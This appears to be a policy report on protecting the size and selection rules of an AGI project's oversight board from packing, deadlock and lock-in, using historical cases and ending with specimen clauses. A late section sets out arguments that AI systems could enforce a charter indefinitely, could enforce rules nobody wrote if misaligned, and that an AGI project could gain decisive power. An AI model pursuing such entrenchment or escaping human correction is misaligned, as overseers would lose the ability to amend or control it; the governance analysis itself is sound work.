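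The Peerage Bill would have nearly frozen the size of the House of Lords. After one last round of new peerages, the king could have created another only when a noble family died out, with an exception for royal princes. The ministers dropped a first version in April 1719 after a public outcry, which Scriptorium's *Account of the Peerage Bill* describes. They introduced a second version that autumn.

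Robert Walpole, the future prime minister, led the opposition to the bill in the House of Commons. In his speech, recorded in British History Online's *The History and Proceedings of the House of Commons*, he mocked James Stanhope, the minister behind the bill, who had recently become a lord and "would now shut up the Door after him". Walpole said other commoners could then enter the Lords only through "the Grave of an extinct noble Family". He also argued that limiting the number of lords would give them more power and upset the balance with the king and the Commons.

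Richard Steele, a writer and member of parliament, objected to the final round of appointments. By his count, it would add eight English peers and replace the 16 seats that the Scottish peers filled by election with 25 hereditary ones. He paraphrased the ministers as promising to make no more peers after this because they would need no more. He also asked how anyone could correct the Lords if they became corrupt, since a fixed house could be reformed only with its own consent.

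James Craggs, who supported the bill, reasonably answered that only good rulers give legislators a chance to fix such flaws, and that this chance might never return. The Commons rejected the bill by 269 votes to 177. The power it would have removed later proved useful, because the threat of new peers made the Lords accept electoral reform in 1832 and limits on their own veto in 1911.

Steele's first objection applies to an oversight board. A law that adds seats, fills them and then forbids further additions lets its sponsors pack the board and prevents others from adding seats in response. If a draft law enlarges an existing board, the new seats should stay empty until someone other than the sponsors can fill them.

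### Why founders protect what they expect to lose

The political scientist Terry Moe explained why politicians build agencies that work worse than they could. A group in power can design an agency as it likes, but its opponents may control that agency after the next election. The group therefore "insulates" the agency, for example by writing detailed rules, limiting political oversight and giving the courts a larger role. It accepts these limits on its own control while in power because they would also limit its opponents.

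*Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2002) allows uncertainty about who will govern to vary, whereas Moe treated it as constant, and this changes the prediction. An earlier version (de Figueiredo, 2001) sets out the model in two stages.

The first stage leaves out insulation. In each period, group A wins power with probability p, and otherwise group B does. The winner runs its own programme and decides whether to cancel the other group's. A programme running alone is worth 1 to its owner and nothing to the other group. If both run, each group gets b, a number between 0 and 1. Once either group cancels, the other retaliates whenever it can. If each period counts for d times as much as the one before it, A will leave B's programme alone only if:

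b ≥ 1 − d × (1 − p)

When d is 0.9, b must be at least 0.55 if A wins half the time. If A wins nine times in ten, b must be at least 0.91, because A has little to fear from retaliation. Restraint is therefore easiest when neither side knows who will win.

In the second stage, each group can insulate its programme by giving up some of the programme's value. The main condition is that when one side is clearly likely to keep winning, only the other side insulates. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an agency is worth 10 a year to its founders while they govern and nothing while their opponents do. With insulation, it is worth 7 every year, whoever governs. Without it, founders who expect to govern in 20% of later years would get an average of 2 a year, so they insulate, while founders who expect to govern in 80% would get 8, so they don't.

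In an even contest, each side would get 5 without insulation, and both would choose insulation. If insulation reduced the yearly value to 4, neither would choose it. This matches another of de Figueiredo's results, that greater uncertainty makes both sides more likely to choose the same way.

A party that expects to lose the next election may demand strong protection for the board's size and selection rules because it cares about safety, but it would make the same demand if it only wanted to keep its appointees. Its willingness to let opponents choose some of the first members is a better test of its motives.

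Moe also argued, with Michael Caldwell, that the best form of insulation depends on the system of government. A US statute tends to last because so many people can block its repeal. In a parliamentary system, a new majority can usually repeal a statute at once, so founders who want protection need something stronger than a statute.

### Hungary's two-thirds laws

In 2011, Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, and its ally passed a new constitution without opposition votes. It required a two-thirds vote of parliament to change laws on many subjects. Constitutional Court judges served for twelve years and the chief prosecutor for nine. Parliament elected both by a two-thirds vote, and if it could not agree on a new chief prosecutor, the old one stayed. A Fiscal Council could veto the budget, and the president could dissolve a parliament that had not passed a budget by the end of March.

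Fidesz doesn't fit de Figueiredo's condition well, because it built this system at the height of its power and won the next three elections. It was probably willing to lock in its laws because doing so restricted it very little. Fidesz held two thirds of the seats for 14 of its 16 years in office, so it could usually change the locked laws itself. A supermajority rule mainly restricts governments with fewer seats than the one that passed it.

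The lock was tested in April 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of 199 seats, according to Topky.sk's *Čaká Maďarsko veľká zmena?*. A two-thirds majority requires 133. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would still have had a comfortable majority, but it would have needed votes from other parties to change the constitution or any two-thirds law.

With 141 seats, the governing majority could change almost anything. On 13 July Hungary's parliament passed a constitutional amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz absent. According to Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*, the amendment dismissed President Tamás Sulyok, abolished the Fiscal Council's veto, reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority and restored an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges.

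Sulyok had refused to resign, but he signed the amendment that removed him. The age limit forced out four of the Court's fifteen judges. One was its president, Péter Polt, whom Fidesz had moved to the Court in 2025 after many years as chief prosecutor. Székelyhon's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság elnökét Magyarországon* (2026) reports that parliament has elected six new judges since July, including replacements for judges who left for other reasons.

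The six new judges are two short of a majority, and earlier parliaments elected the rest. On 2 November the judges chose one of the six, Pál Sonnevend, as president in a secret ballot. He had criticised the constitutional changes made under Fidesz, as 444.hu's *Sonnevend Pál az Alkotmánybíróság elnöke, a testület iránti bizalom helyreállítását ígéri* (2026) reports. The new judges could not elect him by themselves, so some of the earlier appointees probably voted for him, which suggests that a party's appointees don't always stay loyal after it loses power.

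Tisza's opponents did not accept the result. Fidesz boycotted the election of the new judges, and Népszava's *A Fidesz-frakció az új alkotmánybírák megválasztásában sem vesz részt* quotes the party's promise to review every decision after it restores what it considers constitutional order. Human Rights Watch compared the amendment with Fidesz's own methods. One clause bars anyone who has served twelve years from running for parliament again, which excludes several leading Fidesz politicians.

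András Baka, a former Supreme Court president whose term Fidesz cut short in 2011, defended the removals in Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar*. He said that a country under the rule of law could not use such measures, but that Fidesz had put officials like Sulyok in place to keep its system alive after an election defeat. In August, parliament elected Baka to succeed Sulyok.

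Tisza now has the same opportunity that Fidesz had. Dawn's *Hungary's parliament okays amendment to oust president* reports that in July Magyar promised to begin drafting a new constitution in the autumn with public participation. His party also plans an electoral law that would make any single party unlikely to win two thirds again. This would protect Hungary from another party like Fidesz. But if Tisza writes the constitution alone and then changes the electoral system, it will have used a power that its successors are unlikely to have.

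Under Hungary's two-thirds lock, a small difference in the size of the new government's majority determined whether it could remove its predecessor's appointees in three months or would have to work with them for years. An oversight board would be safer if its first members had support from both sides, because each side would then have less reason to remove them.

### How long the first majority lasts

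Suppose one side fills all nine seats on a new board but soon loses power, and its opponents fill every seat that becomes vacant. As in earlier examples, approving a training run takes six votes and blocking one takes four. How long the first side keeps control depends on when its appointees' terms end.

| When seats expire | First side loses its majority | First side can no longer block a run |
|---|---|---|
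| Three every two years | Year 4 | Year 4 |
| One every year | Year 5 | Year 6 |
| Three every three years | Year 6 | Year 6 |
| All nine together after nine years | Year 9 | Year 9 |

In the first row, the side has six members left after two years and three after four. With the terms staggered this way, its majority lasts less than half as long as in the last row, and a later government can't fill all nine seats at once.

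Requiring a two-thirds vote to elect successors can undo this benefit. Suppose a legislature of 100 elects the members, and the first side falls from 67 seats to 34. The other 66 legislators still cannot elect anyone without its votes. If a holdover rule keeps members in office until their successors are elected, the first side can keep its nine members there indefinitely by rejecting every candidate.

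Without the holdover rule, the same 34 legislators can empty the board by blocking replacements. Six members remain after two years, so any approval must be unanimous. Three remain after four years, too few to approve anything, and none remain after six. The project then stops if it needs the board's approval, and otherwise continues without the board's oversight. Empty seats have weakened the US nuclear safety board in much the same way.

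Under a two-thirds rule, a party with more than a third of the Senate can block every successor. Both main US parties have held more than a third continuously since 1967, so either could have done this at any time since then. A drafter who wants the two-thirds vote also needs to limit how long members can stay after their terms end, and to provide a fallback appointment that the same minority cannot block.

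### Comparing terms with AI timelines

Four years may be a long time in AI, even though it is short for a constitutional court. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, gave March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. Such a system could greatly speed up work toward AGI, though it isn't the same as AGI and the company may miss its target.

Other forecasts put AGI later. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, put the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June, gives median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records. Both medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100 and use a demanding definition of it. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median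 expert substantially underestimates progress.

Suppose the first members take office in January 2028, which would be quick for a board that no legislature has yet approved.

| Forecast | Three seats expire every two years | All nine expire together |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher, March 2028 | First majority in control | First majority in control |
| First general AI system, October 2032 | First majority ended nine months earlier | First majority in control |
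| AGI, 2047 or 2050 | First majority long gone | First majority long gone |

The first members will make the early decisions about these systems if OpenAI's forecast is right, however the drafter staggers their terms. If Metaculus's forecast is right, the staggering determines whether they are still in control when the systems arrive. The slowest forecasts leave plenty of time for rotation, but even then the first members could remain in office if the rules let them stay on indefinitely after their terms end.

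The first decisions may also limit what later members can do. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that the governing board of the first AGI project would, by default, have the final say over the values and instructions the developers give the system. If AI then improved very quickly, the project could become powerful enough to decide what happens to the rest of the world. They call this speculative and don't claim it is the most likely outcome. If it happened in 2029, replacing the board's members in 2032 would be too late.

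The drafter can include staggered terms without choosing one forecast, because they help under the slower forecasts and do little harm under the faster ones. But only rules about who chooses the first members can protect decisions made in the board's first two years.

### Splitting the first nominations

The most direct way to prevent lock-in is to keep any one side from filling the first board. For example, the government could choose three members, the largest opposition party three, and a guarantor outside politics the other three. If approving a run takes six of the nine votes, neither party's appointees can approve or block one alone.

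This works from the first day, but only if the nominators are independent of each other. If the government also controls the guarantor, it has six seats and can approve anything. Giving seats to politicians may also produce members who vote as their party wishes. The drafter can reduce this risk by requiring each nominator to choose from a list of qualified candidates that someone else has prepared.

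The law should identify the opposition by its role rather than by name. Tisza held no seats after Hungary's 2022 election, so a law that divided nominations among the parties then in parliament would have given it none four years later.

The US Constitution limits who could appoint the board's members. A 1974 federal law let congressional leaders choose four of the six voting members of the Federal Election Commission. The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) because only the president, a court or the head of a department can appoint officials with significant executive power. The same rule would almost certainly apply to an AGI oversight board.

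By custom, the president usually accepts recommendations from the other party's Senate leader for some seats, and the Senate confirms nominees in pairs. A party limit in the statute doesn't stop the president from leaving the other party's seats empty. If the law lets the board start work only once both parties' nominees are in office, neither side can start with a board made up only of its own members. But either side could then keep the board from ever starting, so this rule makes sense only if the AGI project also has to wait for the board.

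### Drawing short first terms by lot

Staggering the seats requires some of the first members to serve shorter terms than their successors. If the founders choose who gets the longer terms, they can favour their own side even on a mixed board.

Suppose the founders have five members on the board and their opponents have four, with three seats expiring every two years. The founders give the two-year terms to three of their opponents' members. If the opponents are in government when those terms end, they can only replace their own members, so the founders keep their 5 to 4 majority until year four.

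Using a lottery to choose which three of the nine members leave after year two nearly always prevents the founders from locking in their majority. If the new government fills the empty seats with opponents, the founders keep their majority only if all three departing members come from the four-member minority. That happens in four of the 84 possible draws, or about 5% of the time.

The International Criminal Court drew lots to set the term lengths of its first 18 judges, who took office in 2003. A third got terms of three years, a third six and a third nine. Those with three-year terms could stand for a full term afterwards, which was fairer to them. But an oversight board's ban on renewal should also apply to members with short terms, even though some good candidates may then refuse to serve.

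Drawing lots to decide which members leave first doesn't help if one side holds all nine seats, because that side's majority ends in year four whatever the order. Lots also don't affect decisions made before the first terms end. They are therefore a useful addition to split nomination but a poor substitute for it.

### Delaying the lock

A delayed lock makes the board's composition rules hard to change, but only after a set date or event, such as the next election. Until then, an ordinary vote can still change them. Founders who don't know whether they will win that election have a reason to write rules they could accept if they lost.

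In the US, a lock that depends on the next national election would take effect in November 2028 at the earliest, eight months after OpenAI's target date. A government that wanted a training run approved before then could still pack the board.

A second problem is that any closing date gives one majority the last chance to add seats. If the lock closes when the new legislature first meets, the outgoing majority can add seats in its last weeks, and the lock will then protect them. If it closes a few months later, the new majority can do the same. A better clause would cancel any change to the composition rules made before the lock closed, along with any appointments that depended on it, unless both the old and the new legislature had approved the change.

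Alternatively, the drafter can lock the rules immediately and delay the appointments. The legislature sets the number of seats at nine and divides the power to nominate now, but the seats stay empty until after the election. The founders then cannot be sure who will use the rules they wrote. This avoids the rush to add seats but leaves the project without a permanent board in the meantime.

Either delay works better when the election is more uncertain. A party that is 90% sure of winning gives up very little by waiting. In de Figueiredo's model, too, the side most likely to win has the least reason for restraint.

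### Starting with an interim board

An interim board with the power to refuse training runs could fill the gap. Its members and composition rules would last only until a fixed date and would not be entrenched. MacAskill and Hadshar want the first AGI project to have an explicitly temporary arrangement of this kind, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years. They argue that designing permanent institutions for a world with AGI is very hard, and that people will do it better later, with more thought and help from AI.

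This avoids giving the first appointees permanent protection, but leaves them without protection when they may need it most. An interim board that refused to approve a run would be as easy to pack as any other body under ordinary law. And if the project has become far more powerful than everyone else by the time of the renegotiation, as the proposal's scenario suggests it could, the people who control it will have little reason to offer others fair terms.

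Temporary institutions can become permanent. West Germany adopted its Basic Law in 1949 as a provisional text, and it is still Germany's constitution. That turned out well, but a temporary board could survive in the same way because nobody agreed on a replacement. Its powers should end on a fixed date, and no training runs should be allowed after that until a permanent board takes over.

Barring interim members from the permanent board would give them less to gain from writing its rules in their own favour. France's Constituent Assembly did something similar in 1791, when its members made themselves ineligible for the first legislature under the constitution they were drafting. As a result, the new legislature began without the people who knew that constitution best. This could be a serious loss for an AGI board, because few candidates have the right expertise.

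### Veil-of-ignorance rules

Several of these remedies work by making the founders unsure whom a rule will favour. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, calls these "veil rules", after the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Real legislators do know their place, but a veil rule keeps them from knowing who will gain from their decision, so even selfish legislators have a reason to choose fairly.

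One of Vermeule's examples is the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, which delays any change in congressional pay until after the next election of representatives, so members who vote for a raise cannot be certain they will receive it. The uncertainty is small, however, because about nine in ten House members who seek re-election typically win. Vermeule also discusses using random choice and making decisions last longer, since it is harder to predict who will benefit over several decades.

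Random selection could decide the members as well as their terms. A guarantor could assemble a pool of 30 qualified candidates and draw nine by lot, so that nobody could choose the majority directly. But small draws are often lopsided. If 15 candidates lean towards each side, one side or the other will get at least six of the nine seats about 43% of the time. Drawing four members from each side and having those eight choose the ninth would avoid this, provided that someone trustworthy can sort the candidates by side. Either way, whoever assembles the pool needs to be as independent as an appointing authority.

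Vermeule argues that veil rules can deprive decision-makers of useful information and weaken their motive to act at all. The loss of motive matters more for a new board, because legislators may fight hard for a board that their own side will control but put less effort into one that might refuse their own government. If they lose interest, the board may never be created. Vermeule explains the existing US Constitution and makes no claims about how to design a new one, so applying his argument to an oversight board goes further than he does.

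Short AI timelines also make it easier for founders to predict which side a rule will favor. If every year matters equally, founders can't easily exploit a rule that will last for 50 years, because power will probably change hands many times. But founders who think the decisive training run will happen in 2028 care mainly about who sits on the board that year, and they may already know who that will be.

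## Avoiding deadlock and allowing correction

Locking the board's size and selection rules can leave seats empty, because people who can block a change to the rules can often block appointments too. It also makes it harder to fix a rule that turns out to be wrong. If an appointment is blocked, someone else should have to fill the seat by a deadline. There should also be a lawful way to change a bad rule, but one that a hostile majority can't easily use.

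### The WTO's Appellate Body

The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles trade disputes between its 166 members. A panel rules first, and the losing country can appeal to the Appellate Body. Under the WTO's treaty on disputes, this body has seven members who serve four-year terms, and three of them hear each appeal. Governments appoint them by consensus. An appointment fails if any country at the meeting formally objects, so a single country can keep a seat empty.

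The United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body since 2017, according to St. James's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. The block began under President Trump, and Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* points out that the Biden administration did not lift it. Two members' terms expired in December 2019, leaving one member, too few to hear an appeal. That member's term ended a year later.

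All seven seats on the Appellate Body are still empty. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling them. The United States refused again. It argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and it lists 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Colombia replied that the treaty obliges members to fill vacancies as they arise. It does, but it has no provision for what happens when a member ignores that duty.

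Because the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body are empty, a country that loses a case can keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one can hear. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) cites a WTO official's count of 25 such appeals. Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States blocked appointments to the body for the 95th time and also appealed a ruling against some of its own tax credits.

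Other members have built a substitute, in which participants agree to send appeals between them to arbitration. By September it had 62 participants, which account for over 60% of world trade, according to McLoone (2026), in *Cambodia Joins WTO Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*. The WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a "myth" that the system does not function (The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026)). She has some evidence, since in the two years to March 2026 members accepted five panel rulings without appeal and resolved eight other disputes themselves (EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*). But the arrangement binds only countries that join, and the United States has not. An AGI oversight board could not rely on a voluntary substitute, because the government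 it was meant to restrain could stay out.

The American complaint should also worry a drafter, because a rule that is too hard to correct can give someone a reason to cause a deadlock. A country that thought the Appellate Body had misread the treaty had little chance of correcting that reading, which would have taken the agreement of most other members, but it could block appointments alone.

### Writing a fallback appointment

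The deadline in a fallback appointment rule should run automatically, so nobody can delay it by withholding a notice or refusing to meet. For a term that ends on a known date, the countdown can start six months before that date. If one body nominates and another confirms, each needs its own deadline. Otherwise, a president could nominate someone on the last day and blame the legislature for the empty seat.

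It is hard to decide who should make an appointment when the usual process deadlocks. Suppose an appointment needs two thirds of a legislature, but only a simple majority after 90 days. A party with 56 of 100 seats then has no reason to compromise, because it can wait and appoint whomever it likes.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill models his AGI project, had a similar rule. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that under its first agreements, important decisions needed the votes of the United States plus another 12.5%. For some of them, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so they and the United States could then go ahead without any European vote. This stopped the Europeans from blocking a launch forever,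 but it also let the other four win by waiting two months. That may be acceptable for a satellite budget, but it is much riskier for a seat that could decide who controls a board.

A safer fallback is a random draw from a list of qualified candidates. Suppose each side values a member from its own camp at 1, a member from the other camp at 0 and a compromise candidate at 0.6. If each camp has half the candidates on the list, waiting for the draw is worth 0.5 to each side, so both prefer the compromise. If 80% of the candidates are from the government's camp, waiting is worth 0.8 to the government, so it will reject every compromise. In general, a side gains by waiting when its share of the list is larger than the value it puts on a compromise. If the two sides are so hostile that a compromise is worth only 0.4 to each, both will wait even when the list is evenly split, but the draw will still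 fill the seat.

Whoever makes fallback appointments should have no other part in the appointment process. A president who nominates members and can appoint them alone if the legislature misses its deadline has a reason to nominate people the legislature will reject. The same problem arises if the fallback authority schedules the confirmation vote or compiles the list of candidates. If the fallback authority must be a political body, the drafter can reduce what it gains by returning the seat to the original appointing authority when the term ends, as Germany does for its constitutional court.

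The fallback member should serve the full term, even if the original authority later agrees on someone else. Otherwise, a government could wait to see how the fallback member votes and make an appointment only if it disliked the result. A guaranteed full term also gives the original authority a stronger reason to meet its deadline.

A clause for a constitution or treaty could read:

> If the appointing authority has not filled a seat by the day it falls empty, or within 60 days of an unexpected vacancy, the registrar of the constitutional court shall draw a name in public within seven days. The draw uses the list of qualified candidates as it stood one year earlier. The person drawn takes office the next day and serves the rest of the term. Only the court may extend these deadlines.

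Using last year's list makes it harder to add friendly candidates once a vacancy is expected. The final step also requires no one's agreement, and the WTO's treaty has no such step.

A US statute probably could not contain this clause, because the president would have to nominate the board's members and the Senate confirm them. The Constitution has its own fallback, which lets the president fill seats temporarily while the Senate is in recess. Because this favours the president, the Senate often holds very short sessions to avoid a recess. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court accepted these sessions as valid and ruled that President Obama had filled three seats on the labour board unlawfully. A US federal board would therefore depend mainly on a limited holdover rule and on the rule that nobody can approve a run without a quorum.

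### Locking a few rules hard and the rest lightly

A fallback would have kept the Appellate Body staffed, but it would not have settled the dispute over how the body interpreted the treaty. Settling that kind of dispute requires a way to change the rules.

*Tiered Constitutional Design* (Dixon and Landau, 2018) recommends an easy amendment procedure by default and a harder one for the "democratic minimum core", the institutions and rights that competitive elections depend on. Technical provisions, such as a formula for sharing tax revenue, often need updating, while changes to how judges are chosen are seldom urgent and can do great harm. A single, moderately hard procedure may therefore make the tax formula too hard to update and still leave the rules for choosing judges too easy to change.

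Donald Lutz's study of thirty national constitutions found that countries were more likely to replace a constitution if it was either very easy or very hard to amend. The same could happen to an oversight board. If a government cannot fix a small problem with the board's rules, it has more reason to abolish the board and start again.

South Africa's constitution has tiers of this kind. Most amendments need two thirds of the National Assembly. A change to the founding values, or to the amendment rule itself, needs 75% and the support of six of the nine provinces. Because the amendment rule is on the highest tier, a party with two thirds of the seats can't first lower the 75% threshold and then change the founding values.

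Drafters can misuse the top tier by putting too much in it. Ecuador's constitution allows only a constituent assembly, a special body elected to write a constitution, to restrict rights. In 2014 the country's Constitutional Court held that presidential term limits could be removed through the easiest procedure, partly because this expanded the right to stand for election. When a new president wanted to restore the limits in 2017, the Court threatened to be an obstacle, since restoring them would restrict that right and so could require a constituent assembly. He avoided this only by scheduling a referendum before the Court could rule. The tiers had made the dangerous change easier to make than to reverse. Before choosing a tier for any change, a drafter should check which procedure would apply to reversing it.

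Dixon and Landau also doubt that a list of protected rules can cover every attack, so they favour adding a broad principle that courts can apply to new ones. They concede that the public can defend a clear rule more easily, which is a good reason to state the number of seats as a plain figure, even if the text also directs courts to consider a law's effect.

Dixon and Landau are wary of rules that nobody can ever change. Honduras had one that limited presidents to a single term. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya tried to hold a poll on replacing the constitution, opponents accused him of wanting to stay in office, and the army removed him. Dixon and Landau think the clause may have added to the frustration on both sides, because it left them no agreed way to change the limit. They report the legal scholar Richard Albert's suggestion that such a rule be unchangeable for a set period and hard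 to change afterwards.

The number of board seats, the appointing authorities, the votes needed for approval and the amendment rule belong on the hard tier. Most other composition rules can go on a lighter tier that requires, for example, a simple majority vote both before and after an election. Deadlines can go on the lighter tier too, but only within limits set on the hard tier. Otherwise, a majority could cut the deadline for filling a seat from 60 days to one, and nearly every appointment would pass to the fallback authority.

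### Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause forces legislators to reconsider a rule before it expires, but it also favours those who want the rule to lapse. Suppose a US statute creates a board and expires after six years. Before then, opponents have to pass a new law to abolish the board. At the six-year mark, either chamber can end it by not voting to renew it, and the president can end it by vetoing the renewal, unless Congress overrides the veto.

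This happened at the WTO in 2026. Since 1998, its members had agreed, for limited periods, not to charge customs duties on digital products such as software downloads and e-books. The United States and the European Union wanted to make this permanent, while some developing countries worried about lost revenue. Members failed to reach a consensus at a conference in Cameroon, and Mail & Guardian reports that the agreement lapsed on 30 March. By May, 60 members had agreed to ban the duties permanently among themselves.

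The threat of expiry can also force supporters to make concessions. A government might agree to renew the board only if it got three extra seats, which would be packing by another route. What each side can demand depends on what happens if nobody acts:

| Result if nobody acts by the date | Who gains by waiting |
|---|---|
| The board ends and the project continues | People who want no oversight |
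| The board ends and so does permission to train | People who want to stop the project |
| The board continues, but an ordinary vote can now change its rules | Whoever expects to have a majority after that date |
| The board and its lock both continue | Whoever the present rules favour |

The first row is the worst for an oversight board, because a government that wants to train without approval can achieve that by doing nothing. The second suits an interim board, because a government that needs approvals then has to help set up the permanent board. For a permanent board, the last row is usually the safest, with a scheduled review to make up for its rigidity.

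A review needs the power to force a vote, or the people whom the rules favour will ignore it. Florida has a commission that meets every 20 years and can put constitutional amendments directly to the voters, who approved all seven of its proposals on the 2018 ballot. But the governor and the leaders of the legislature choose most of its members, so a single party can dominate it. Several authorities should therefore appoint the members of a board's review panel. Changes to the hard tier should still need the full amendment procedure, so the panel's power would be to make the legislature vote on a repair by a set date.

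### How Intelsat renegotiated its terms

Intelsat shows that a dominant country can accept a planned loss of power. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed its interim agreements. Votes depended on use of the system, so the United States had 60.1% of them. Its share would shrink as other countries joined, but the agreements kept it from falling below 50.5%.

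In return, the United States had to convene talks on definitive terms. Forethought's history of Intelsat describes this promise mainly as a concession to the Europeans, who could hope for a better bargain later because all sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink. The Americans wanted speed and control over the early decisions, such as the type of satellite, and cared less about their influence afterwards.

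The interim committee reported on the options in December 1968, and the first conference opened in February 1969. The two sides disagreed until Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970. Negotiators agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, once two thirds of the members had signed. The new terms capped the US share of the vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. They also moved management from an American company to Intelsat itself over several years.

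The United States therefore lost its majority nine years after the first agreements and four years after the talks began. It gained from delay because it kept its larger vote in the meantime, and its negotiators had tried to make the interim period as long as possible. They probably gave way because a global network needed other countries to build or host ground stations.

### MacAskill's deadline for definitive terms

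MacAskill's draft treaty for an AGI project copies this approach. In Forethought's text of the draft, the treaty is an "interim arrangement" that requires definitive terms within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. Intelsat's history makes the clause's weaknesses easier to see.

The draft has no rule for what happens if the talks fail. If the interim terms continued, the United States would keep its 52% of the equity and could gain by stalling. A default could change this, for example by cutting the US share of the vote to 40% on the due date unless the founders had agreed otherwise. The United States would then lose control of routine decisions but could still block any that needed two thirds of the vote.

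The starting date is also open to dispute. The draft defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, and an expert committee may decide when a system meets this standard. The draft's list of major decisions doesn't include choosing that committee, so the United States could apparently choose it with a simple majority. A cautious or loyal committee could then delay the start of the five-year clock for a long time. The 2045 limit helps only if AGI arrives in 2040 or later, or if the committee stalls for years.

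The most serious problem is that bargaining power may shift in the opposite direction from how it did in Intelsat. Forethought's study acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing. The other founders have leverage now because the United States depends on foreign chip suppliers, but according to the study, that dependence could end once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI. Five years after AGI, the other founders might have little left to offer or withhold.

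The talks should therefore begin before AGI, while the other founders can still refuse to supply chips. The treaty could require the talks to start once the project's models do most of its AI research, or on a fixed date if that comes first. If the new talks took as long as Intelsat's, they would have to start within a year of AGI to meet even a five-year deadline.

### If AGI enforces the charter

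People have often escaped bad rules without formally changing them. Officials stop enforcing a rule, judges reinterpret it, or the staff who must carry it out refuse. In *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought's *Carl Shulman* page dates to October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make an argument which implies that these ways out may close. It has three main premises:

1. Computers can preserve a detailed statement of an institution's goals almost indefinitely, because error correction repairs damaged copies. AI systems that understood the founders' intentions could apply the statement to new cases.
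2. AGI systems could pursue those goals reliably. They would not have to retire or die, and many copies could check one another and restore any copy whose goals had drifted.
3. An institution with overwhelming economic and military power could defend itself against anyone who wanted to overturn it.

They conclude that AGI would make it technically possible for such an institution to last for millions of years, and perhaps much longer, but they do not predict that anyone will do this.

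If this argument is right, an oversight board's charter could become much harder to escape. AI systems would not tire of enforcing a rule, a stored record of the founders' intentions would leave less room for reinterpretation, and enforcement would not depend on human staff, who might refuse. Some of this would help protect the board. Poland's government packed a court partly by ignoring its rulings, which would be harder to do to a board if an AI system controlled the data centre and accepted only approvals from lawful members. But the system would enforce a mistake in the charter just as strictly.

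The argument is open to several objections. The second premise assumes that developers can make AI systems follow a charter faithfully for a very long time, which nobody knows how to do. If they fail, the systems might enforce rules that nobody wrote. The third premise does not fit a national oversight board, which would have rivals abroad and a legislature above it, though it could fit a project with a decisive lead over everyone else. Powerful people may also prefer to keep their freedom to change the rules, although a majority that expects to lose the next election has less reason to want that freedom.

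In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since provided a much more detailed argument, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years.

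A drafter can act on the much weaker claim that AI enforcement could make informal ways out unreliable within a few decades. The charter then needs formal ones that work. Any AI system that enforces the charter should be instructed to follow the composition rules as lawfully amended, not as first written, and to accept a named human court's ruling on whether an amendment is valid. MacAskill's draft already lets a two-thirds vote constrain the values and instructions that developers give the AI, for example to prevent loyalty to a single country or person. The requirement to follow lawful amendments and court rulings could go in the same place. It would make the amendment rule even more important to protect, because whoever could change the charter could also change what the AI enforced.

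## Drafting a combined design and testing it against attempts to override it

The clauses below combine several protections for the size and selection rules of a nine-seat board overseeing a US government AGI project. They are an illustration written for this report, not a published proposal. They assume the board has to start under an ordinary statute, which makes drafting difficult because a later Congress can repeal any clause, and the president alone can nominate members and can dismiss them at will.

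### The specimen clauses

> 1. **Seats.** The Board has nine members, each with one vote.
> 2. **Appointment.** The President nominates the members and the Senate confirms them. No more than five may belong to the same party. The Senate leader of the largest party other than the President's may recommend candidates for the other four seats.
> 3. **Terms.** A member serves one six-year term and cannot serve another. Three terms end on 31 January of each even-numbered year. A change to the length of terms does not apply to sitting members.
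> 4. **First members.** The Board cannot approve anything until all nine first members have taken office. They then draw lots in public to decide which three leave on each of the next three dates in clause 3.
> 5. **Approval and quorum.** Nobody may start a covered training run, or use a covered model inside the project, until six members have approved that step. With fewer than six members in office, the Board cannot approve anything. The Board cannot delegate its power to approve. Any member, acting alone, may demand documents, question the project's staff and report to Congress.
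> 6. **Holdover.** A member whose term has ended stays until a successor takes office, for up to one year.
> 7. **Fallback.** For each member, the President nominates and the Senate confirms an alternate from the same party, or with no party if the member has none. The alternate fills the seat whenever it is empty, for up to two years.
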